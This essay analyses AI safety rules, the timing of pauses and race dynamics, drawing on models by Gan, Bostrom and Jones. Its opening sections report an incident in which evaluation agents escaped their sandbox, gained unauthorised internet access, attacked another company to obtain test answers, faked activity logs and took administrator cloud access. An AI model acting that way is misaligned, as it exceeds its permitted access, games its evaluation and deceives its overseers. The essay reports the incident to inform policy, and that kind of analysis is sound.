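The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models were running as agents, taking many steps without human direction. They attacked Hugging Face to look for the test answers, though nobody had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before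 OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Around the end of May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving each other messages on an improvised board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same board on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. According to CyberScoop, it concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

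Rule B would not have covered the breach. The breach came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so there was no public release to delay. A hold might slightly increase this kind of danger, because a company that can't sell its best model has more reason to find internal uses for it. A hold is useful for preventing criminals from misusing a new model and for finding faults before millions of people depend on it.

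Rule A did apply to OpenAI, but SB 53 probably didn't require a report. Arnold and Llerena note that the laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53. Since the breach hurt nobody, the only category that might have fitted is deception of the developer. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED reads the law as excluding safety evaluations like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, not deception. They consider the higher risk of catastrophe the hardest condition to meet. According to Mission Local, an independent report later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe was materially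 higher.

A broader version of Rule A might have helped. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 so that some kinds of incident counted only if they caused harm. If the law had instead covered any failure to contain a model, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the unauthorised internet access that its team saw about a month before June 27. California would then have known by the middle of June. Many of the key events took place between July 7 and 13, the only period that OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

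Even so, officials could have done little with the warning. Existing laws require a report to include little more than a date and a brief summary, and SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a test. The most likely benefit is indirect, because staff who know they must report an escape may be less willing to let an evaluation continue. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Goryachev. Both changes would apply at the stage when this breach happened.

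Rule C would probably have made no difference either. A ceiling well above the size of current models would have allowed OpenAI to train the models involved, and a limit on automated AI research would not have stopped it from testing their hacking skills. A much lower ceiling might have prevented OpenAI from building the research model, but with a far longer delay. California's November proposals for independent testing throughout training and for emergency shutdowns come closer to what was needed.

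The breach did limited damage, and it is better evidence of where accidents can start than of how likely a catastrophe is. But Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If a company can't keep its own models out of such systems, its written description of how it protects those systems from spies deserves little confidence.

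### Safety productivity

Delay lowers risk only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. Safety productivity is the amount of risk that safety research removes per month of delay, or per unit of computing power. Nobody has measured it. The economist Li Gan shows how much depends on it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

Gan models the period between the first AI system that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Computing power doubles every six months. The chance of catastrophe in any month is roughly

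(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × *e*^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower development means more months of running dangerous models, and the same total danger from advancing. If *S* doesn't grow, slowing down therefore makes matters worse.

To estimate how fast *S* grows, Gan uses another judgment from the AI Futures Project, that strict outside risk assessments with a government cap would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to have that effect, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger, leaving about 36 percent after a year. The 8.3 percent figure is therefore based on a forecasting group's opinion, not on measurements of what safety researchers achieve.

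Gan then tests whether a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than 12 months, about the time a rival is assumed to need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, 30 months isn't enough, and the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule.

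One workable plan is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years. If the regulator can be sure the original productivity figure is right, 7.5 months of safety work is enough and the loss falls to 4.1 percent.

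Several changes to the assumptions would reverse or weaken this result.

- If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the share of computing power used for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their research with models 21 months out of date raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the added delay comes when AI is already dangerous.
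- If half of what researchers learn from weaker models no longer applies to stronger ones, the plan of learning first needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.
- If a pause comes too late, it adds danger. With safety work continuing at its usual share, the turning point is just before month 16 of 18. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also warns that a badly timed pause can backfire, an argument that belongs with the costs of later arrival.

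Gan also compares types of rule under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers, which leaves less for capability research, lowers the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. Requiring them to use older models for research lowers it by as much as 36 points or raises it by as much as 12, depending on the assumptions. A version of Rule C that only restricts automated research might therefore not reduce risk. It is much more likely to do so if it also moves the freed computing power into safety.

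### Removing risk without delaying AI

More safety research need not slow progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario to examine whether capability research or customers should give up the computing power for it. The scenario starts with 50 percent of computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The safety figure is an assumption, though Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of 2026.

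In the model, if customers give up the computing power, every advance in capability still arrives on its original date, so the country's lead doesn't shrink. If customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, safety research can have almost 15 percent of computing power throughout, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of that computing power early lowers the chance to 51 percent, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger ahead. With the same early use, a starting chance of 25 percent falls to 14 percent.

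That conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that the growth of computing power doesn't depend on sales, so a company that serves fewer customers can still buy as many chips. If lost sales meant fewer chips, some of the delay would return. The same assumption matters for Rule B.

Capability research should also give up computing power for safety if delay does customers little harm. That depends mainly on whether customers can immediately use the computing power that researchers no longer need when the 18 months end. If they can, they lose a lot when AI is finished late, and taking the computing power for safety from them during the period does less harm. If they can't, they lose little from delay. Capability research should therefore contribute if the customer share after completion is below 63.5 percent. In the version where customers can't use any more computing power, the best fixed division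 delays AI by 1.2 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 58 to 55 percent.

The answer also changes when capability research uses more than 64 percent of a company's computing power. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as assumed, the answer changes back, and the computing power should come from customers even if they couldn't use more of it later.

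A larger problem is that safety work may make AI more capable. A regulator who sets fixed shares without knowing whether it will could leave the chance of catastrophe almost 6 percentage points higher than necessary. Both papers also assume that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts. If the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe under the fixed shares that Gan recommends is 99 percent.

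We can't estimate from these papers how much risk a real rule would remove, but they show that the amount depends on safety productivity, on whether knowledge carries over to stronger models, and on when the safety work happens. A proposal that specifies only a number of months leaves all three unknown.

### Whether slowing AI also slows safety research

If the best safety research depends on the newest models, a limit on capabilities could also hold back safety research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic raised the possibility that AI could speed up alignment work as it already speeds up the building of new models.

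In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found fixes for all ten kinds of alignment failure it tried to correct, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making the models less capable. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The fixes also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had worked on.

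This is evidence that safety research may be quickly becoming more productive. Opponents of pacing can argue that stronger models will do better safety research, so slowing their development is self-defeating. Supporters can answer that existing models are already useful, and that a pause would give them more time to do that research before anyone builds something more dangerous.

Gan's first paper offers a way to compare these arguments. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months because the models doing it improve. If the knowledge carries over fully to stronger models, the best time to start a year-long pause is still the beginning. If half of it is lost, the best time is month 9, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 more percentage points than pausing at once. In this model, the fact that safety research depends on better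 AI affects when to pause more than whether to pause.

The August results also have limits. Anthropic ran the study on its own model, and a model 4.7 times larger is a modest step compared with superintelligence. Claude was also correcting known failures, and it had benchmarks to measure progress. Anthropic's audits had missed the misalignment behind the company's own hacking incidents. Automated researchers could become excellent at fixing the problems people can measure while the most dangerous ones go unnoticed.

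The practical difficulty with Rule C is separating safety research from capability research. A ban on AI systems that design their successors would need an exception for safety research, or it would stop work like Anthropic's. But the same system can do both kinds of research, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. A company could label capability research as safety, and an inspector might struggle to prove otherwise. Rule A doesn't restrict either kind of research. Under Rule B, a developer's own safety team keeps access to the new model, but independent researchers who aren't approved testers have to wait six months.

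### Expert estimates of the total risk

Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance of an AI catastrophe. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. The AI Futures Project's estimate is 75 percent, but it assumes an uninterrupted race through the most dangerous period.

The value of a month of safety work depends on these totals. The table applies Gan's formula to a pause at the start of the 18 months and keeps the assumption that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of later danger.

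| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | Reduction from a one-month pause | Reduction from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 3.0 points | 35 points |
| 25 percent | 1.8 points | 15 points |
| 10 percent | 0.8 points | 6 points |
| 5 percent | 0.4 points | 3 points |

Halving safety productivity roughly halves the figures for a one-month pause. A reader who accepts the surveys but doubts the 8.3 percent could therefore reasonably estimate the pause's benefit at well under half a percentage point.

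A survey of total risk can't show how much risk one rule removes. The total includes risks from accidents and misuse, and from American and foreign developers. It already reflects the laws and precautions that respondents expect. To work out one rule's effect from the total, someone has to estimate how much of the risk comes from developers the rule binds, how much of that arises in ways the rule addresses, and how often the rule would work.

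Suppose, with invented figures, that the total risk is 10 percent, three-quarters of it comes from developers bound by the rule, and a fifth of that arises in ways the rule addresses. If the rule prevents a tenth of those cases, it removes 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points. Someone else might put the total at 5 percent but expect the rule to prevent half of those cases. By that estimate the rule removes 0.375 points, two and a half times as much, so this person has more reason to support it despite being less worried about AI.

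Believing in superintelligence usually raises a person's estimate of the total danger, mostly by adding the danger of losing control of systems that improve suddenly inside a company. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. If Rule A's tests can't detect such a danger and its quarterly summaries arrive too late, the estimate of how much risk it removes hardly rises. The estimate for a well-designed Rule C rises much more, because that rule slows the process that creates the danger. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is supremely important therefore has a stronger reason to support heavy rules, but not necessarily light ones.

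### Small rules now and harsher rules later

Alexander gives another reason to support light rules. He argues that governments overreact to disasters, and that even a minor one, such as an AI system bringing down a few websites, could affect the AI industry the way the September 11 attacks affected aviation. He thinks a rule is probably worth having if it halves the chance of a near-term catastrophe and adds 1 percent to the cost of training.

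The halving of risk is an assumption, and nothing in the record of SB 53 supports it. The law was in force throughout the weeks when OpenAI's staff overlooked the warning signs. The other half of the argument has better support, since a small accident clearly can increase the pressure for heavy rules. The breach physically hurt nobody, yet Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents. Four months after the breach, California's governor proposed powers to cap recursive self-improvement, though the breach may not have caused that proposal.

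A light rule can be justified on these grounds even if it reduces risk only modestly. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an accident bad enough to produce a law that delays American developers by six months. The expected delay is 1.2 months, or about 37 days. If Rule A delays developers by one day, the low end of the earlier estimate, it saves time overall if it prevents more than about 3 percent of such accidents. At seven days, the high end, it must prevent more than about 19 percent. If slow compliance extends the delay to six weeks, the rule loses time even if it prevents all of them.

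If regulation is a ratchet, as Krishnan thinks, the effect would be the opposite, because each light rule would make the next one easier to pass. Both effects are possible, since a state that already collects reports on AI has the staff and the legal definitions to do more. Those reports might also help legislators write a narrower law after a disaster by showing them what went wrong. That would require companies to report accidents like the one in July.

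A harsher law is not necessarily bad, either. If an accident revealed that AI was more dangerous than legislators had believed, a six-month delay might be the right response. Alexander's argument is strongest when legislators pass a law in panic and it slows developers down without making AI safer.

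## What later arrival costs

A safety rule that delays AI can do harm even if no rival gets ahead. If AI would cure diseases and raise incomes, some people will die or stay poor because it came later. Estimates of this harm differ by a factor of millions, mainly because some people count only those alive now, while others also count everyone who might live in the future. For the second group, a few months' delay matters far less than a small change in the chance that humanity survives.

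### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the 8.2 billion people now alive. To make the case for speed as strong as possible, suppose that AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived. A six-month delay would then mean 31 million deaths, or about 0.4 percent of people now alive, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean 8.2 billion. If only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

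The required cut is smaller if AI is very dangerous, because earlier arrival would save the people who die waiting only if AI arrived safely. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI kills everyone, earlier arrival would save half as many lives on average, so a cut of 0.2 points is enough.

The table applies the same test to delays estimated in earlier sections.

| Rule and delay | Deaths during the delay | Required cut in the chance of everyone dying |
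|---|---|---|
| Rule A (disclosure and testing), one day | 170,000 | 0.002 points |
| Rule A, seven days | 1.2 million | 0.015 points |
| Rule A with slow compliance, six weeks | 7 million | 0.09 points |
| Rule B (a hold before release), six months | 31 million | 0.4 points |
| Rule C (a limit on automated research), one year | 62 million | 0.8 points |
| Rule C, 22 months | 114 million | 1.4 points |

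The figure for Rule B is a maximum, since the developer could use the model for medical research during the hold, and the hold need not delay the next model. For Rule C, the earlier estimate from Gan's model was that a year's pause cuts a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, well over the 0.8 points required. The pause would therefore meet the requirement even if safety research achieved much less than Gan assumes.

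AI won't end all deaths as soon as it arrives. But even if cures would appear gradually over 20 years, a six-month delay could push each of them back by six months, and about as many people would miss them as if they had all arrived at once. The delay would lead to fewer deaths if something other than AI, such as the length of clinical trials, determines when patients get a cure, or if AI would prevent only some deaths. If it would prevent a fifth of them, the required cut for a six-month delay is about 0.08 points.

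The more important someone believes AI to be, the more a delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile, but only up to a point. If someone expects AI to prevent 1 percent of deaths and give each person it saves another ten years, a six-month delay loses about 3 million years of life. A catastrophe that took 40 years from everyone would lose about 330 billion, so the delay has to cut the risk by only 0.001 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who expects AI to end death altogether needs a cut about 400 times larger. After that, the required cut stops rising. If AI would let people live for 10,000 years instead of 1,000, both the people who die waiting and the people who die in a catastrophe lose ten times as much.

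### Bostrom's break-even

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease. A patient may accept a high risk of dying on the operating table because the disease will otherwise kill them. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, in which a player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe.

His simplest calculation counts only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

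(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

The result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, which is rarely the choice a legislator faces. Even if launching now is better than never launching, waiting a few months might be better still if it makes the launch safer.

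### The best time to launch

Bostrom's later models allow for waiting. Each year, some people die, but safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile until that chance has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 percent), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1 ÷ 1,400) and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would save fewer people on average than would die waiting for it.

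The table gives the best waiting time for different starting risks and rates of safety progress, calculated from Bostrom's formula.

| Starting risk | 1 percent of risk removed a year | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20 percent | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 percent | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
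| 80 percent | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but moderate progress. If research is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme, and a long wait is unnecessary if research is fast enough to complete the safety work soon.

Bostrom then considers people who care 3 percent less about each year than the year before. For them, 1,400 years of life are worth only 1.8 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk for launching now or never drops from 97 to 44 percent. He also considers a better quality of life after superintelligence, which favours an earlier launch. Extra years may also lose value as a life gets longer, which favours a later launch; few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

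The next table shows the effect of each change when the starting risk is 50 percent and safety research removes 10 percent of it a year.

| How people value future years | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| Later years count 3 percent less each year | 11.3 years | 15 percent |
| The same, and life afterwards is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25 percent |
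| The same, and extra years lose value at a typical measured rate | 8.4 years | 21 percent |

The prospect of a better life after superintelligence favours speed only up to a point. In the third case, making that life infinitely good instead of twice as good shortens the wait only from 6.7 to 3.6 years. Once that life is good enough, the main aim is to survive to enjoy it, and people can die either while they wait or in a catastrophe. Someone who believes AI is a thousand times more valuable than Bostrom assumes still has a reason to wait for safety research.

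Bostrom's models probably overstate how many people would die during a short delay. They assume that 2.5 percent of people die each year, because that constant rate gives people an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is 0.75 percent, because most people die old. At that rate, if the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6 percent instead of 19. The death rate would rise over a long wait, as today's population aged.

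### Getting close quickly, then pausing

Safety research may go much faster once researchers have the system they are trying to make safe, because they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, after which the easiest problems are solved and research slows down. By his formula, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above 3.4 percent while research halves it every year, but only if it is above 54 percent once research removes just 2 percent of it a year.

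He therefore often finds that the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up the capability's arrival so that researchers can start the productive stage sooner.

This argument seems to favour delaying release over limiting development, but it assumes that developers can keep a finished system contained while they study it. The Hugging Face breach is a reason to doubt that they can.

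Bostrom also models safety tests that give uncertain results. In this version, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. A rule that ended a hold when test results were good enough would follow this plan more closely than a rule that set every hold at six months. But the tests in his model can only identify obviously terrible systems, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

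The right length of a pause also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. If nearly finished AI systems helped terrorists make biological weapons, each month of waiting would be more dangerous. If ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing, the pause could be much longer. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline is expected to fall by 90 percent within five years. People might then get 50 years of safety research for the same risk of dying that they now run in less than ten.

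### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom says his calculations don't by themselves support any policy, partly because nobody controls exactly when superintelligence arrives. He lists many ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse.

- It might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help.
- It might produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work.
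- An exemption for national security could push research into secret military projects with less oversight.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when the pause ends.
- A temporary pause might become permanent, because the people in charge always have some reason to put off the launch.

He doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers is. Most apply to Rule C and to broader bans. The danger of excessive paperwork applies to Rule A, but disclosure can't create a backlog of unused chips or postpone superintelligence indefinitely. The danger of pausing too early was greater a few years ago, before AI systems did much AI research.

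Bostrom worries least about a leading developer that chooses to pause and use part of its lead to work on safety. This needs no enforcement, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. However, he notes that current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also continue after it was no longer needed. A worldwide ban would prevent research from moving to another country, but that would also make it easier for the ban to become permanent.

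### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Some of the strongest criticism comes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who regards Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects to an analysis that leaves out future generations, especially from a philosopher known for defending their importance. Bostrom states this limit openly and says he has left the wider question for later work. Häggström replies that this lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still encouraging people to act on it. He fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally.

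Häggström also argues that the calculations measure people's welfare but leave out most of what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Quick answers to such a strange question may be unreliable, though, and people do accept dangerous operations when they are ill. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. This objection is hard to dismiss because Bostrom himself makes the comparison with surgery, and surgeons ask for the patient's consent before operating.

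Online critics compared Bostrom's 97 percent break-even risk with a plan to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. The gamble and the plan give the same average life expectancy, yet almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. In one respect the gamble is worse, because it has a 97 percent chance of leaving no survivors. Bostrom replied that the break-even shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people differs morally from allowing technology to advance, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but they also show that average life expectancy is a poor guide to what is right.

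Other critics said that death isn't the worst possible outcome, since whoever controlled superintelligence might enslave everyone else. They also said that Bostrom should have estimated the chance that medicine will extend lives without superintelligence. He agreed that such advances would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that progress has been slow.

Bostrom defended counting only present people as one part of a wider moral view, a part worth studying separately, and said he doesn't endorse it as the whole of morality. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever exist. A critic replied that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. Both can be right, because people may care less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether humanity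 goes extinct.

Even a modest concern for future generations changes Bostrom's results a great deal. One critic asked what would happen if people now alive were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. If the starting risk is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the wait under Bostrom's formula grows from eight months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from 19 to 6 percent.

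Bostrom also points out that, among people alive today, the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Policies that give extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour speed. They would instead favour delay if 70 years made a full life and later years added little, because an early catastrophe would then take most from the young. Bostrom rejects this view of later years, arguing that they seem less valuable today largely because old people are so often ill.

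### Counting future generations

More than twenty years before he wrote about optimal timing, Bostrom considered the same question but counted every possible future person. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument for speed. An advanced civilisation could settle other planets, and the stars near our galaxy could support enormous numbers of people. On a conservative estimate, every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives.

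He then shows that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny share of the time available. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10 million years, or 1 percent of that time. A six-month delay would be worth having if it reduced the chance by one twenty-millionth of a percentage point. When only present lives count, the required reduction is 0.4 points, which is 8 million times as large.

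Bostrom recognised in 2003 that someone who cares only about present people should give more weight to speed, since those people might die before the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper works out that position in detail and doesn't contradict his 2003 paper.

The 2003 argument supports safety, but not always delay. If waiting itself adds even a small risk of extinction, that risk outweighs any loss from arriving late and could rule out waiting. A model by Binder, which Bostrom mentions, compares the risk from launching superintelligence with other risks to humanity that superintelligence might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that war, disease and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and that safety research again removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting then improves humanity's chances until the AI risk falls to about 1 percent, which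 takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20 percent. If the other dangers had a 1 percent chance instead, the best wait would be about eight years.

People can reject Bostrom's enormous numbers without counting only present lives. Many philosophers doubt that failing to create a happy person is a loss as killing one is. But a parent may want her grandchildren to have children, and a scientist may care whether anyone continues her work. For people who take such hopes seriously, the months lost to a light safety rule matter little. Their view of the rule then depends mostly on whether it makes extinction less likely after rivals respond.

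### How much risk economic growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the American economist Charles Jones studies the benefits of higher incomes, which Bostrom's calculations include only as a better quality of life. Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has some chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use the AI for as long as it likes and then stop, keeping the higher incomes.

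The answer depends on how people value a year of life compared with what they consume. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile only if

growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption.

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the left side is 10 and the right side is 6, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, they value life more compared with extra consumption. This raises the right side, and society should stop using the AI when that side reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the left side is 5, so society should never start using it.

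How soon they should stop depends on γ (gamma), a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable to her if γ is 1, a quarter as valuable if γ is 2, and an eighth as valuable if γ is 3. The table gives Jones's results for a 1 percent yearly risk.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
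|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

The difference is so large because γ determines how each person's satisfaction grows with consumption. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, without limit. If γ is 2 or 3, satisfaction approaches a ceiling. On Jones's scale with γ at 2, a year of an average American's life today is worth 6 units, and unlimited wealth would raise that to at most 7. Such a person would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth, if the alternative was to stay at today's income. Believing that AI will make everyone extremely wealthy therefore adds little to the case for risking a catastrophe.

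Jones chose the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent only to illustrate his argument, and the best policy is sensitive to the choice. For someone with a γ of 1, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best policy from 40 years of growth to none. Jones also notes that poorer people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to gamble, so a policy that suits an average American may not suit someone in a poor country.

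His figures apply to the choice of whether to have the growth at all. A safety rule that only postpones the growth gives up much less. A six-month delay loses six months of the eventual gain. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth adds 1 unit a year, so the delay loses at most half a unit. A catastrophe would take about 40 years of life from each person, at 7 units a year, for a loss of 280 units. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by about 0.2 percentage points, and a smaller cut would be enough if future generations counted as well.

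*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to let society pause while AI becomes safer. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results for pauses, and the corrected code shows that pausing is best in some cases. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman on when irreversible harm justifies adopting a technology more slowly.

Longer lives are the main exception to Jones's caution. More goods may add little to a person's life, but extra years give her more time to enjoy what she already has, and they can be compared directly with the years a catastrophe would take away. Suppose 1 percent of people die each year, AI would halve that rate, and people value each year 1 percent less than the one before. AI would then raise the value of their remaining lives from 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years to 1 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 67 years, and they would accept up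 to a 25 percent chance of extinction even if extra income were worth nothing to them.

This explains most of the gap between Jones's cut-offs of 2 to 4 percent and Bostrom's 97 percent. A legislator who expects AI mainly to make people richer should accept only a small risk of catastrophe in exchange. If she expects it to end ageing and counts only people now alive, she could accept a much larger risk. Neither view justifies taking a risk that developers could remove without delay, for instance by paying for better security. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what such protection is worth.

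## How rivals respond when they share the belief

The estimates so far mostly treat the rival's decisions as fixed. But Beijing can accept the argument from competition as easily as Washington can, and if both do, each has to choose its speed while guessing the other's. Game theorists study such choices, usually by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

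### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of an AI race. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill at building AI minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The chance that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, whatever levels the losers chose. If the winner chose 0.6, there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

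Enmity, or *e*, measures how bad each team finds the other's victory. A team counts its own success as 1, a disaster as 0 and a rival's success as 1 − *e*. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Enmity is therefore the value of being first divided by the damage from a catastrophe, or *V* ÷ *D* in the notation of the first section. The invented figures there, 10 and 40, make enmity 0.25. Multiplying both figures by the same number doesn't change enmity, so the teams race no harder.

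Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The leader can be up to 0.3 safer than the follower and still finish first. If full precautions take ten months, a lead of 0.3 is equivalent to three months.

If the leader takes full precautions, the follower can win with a safety level just below 0.7. Winning that way is worth almost 0.7 to the follower, while a safe victory for the leader is worth only 0.5, so the follower cuts its precautions. The leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. The cutting stops when the leader reaches 0.6. To win from there, the follower would have to go below 0.3, and letting the leader win is already worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In general,

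leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

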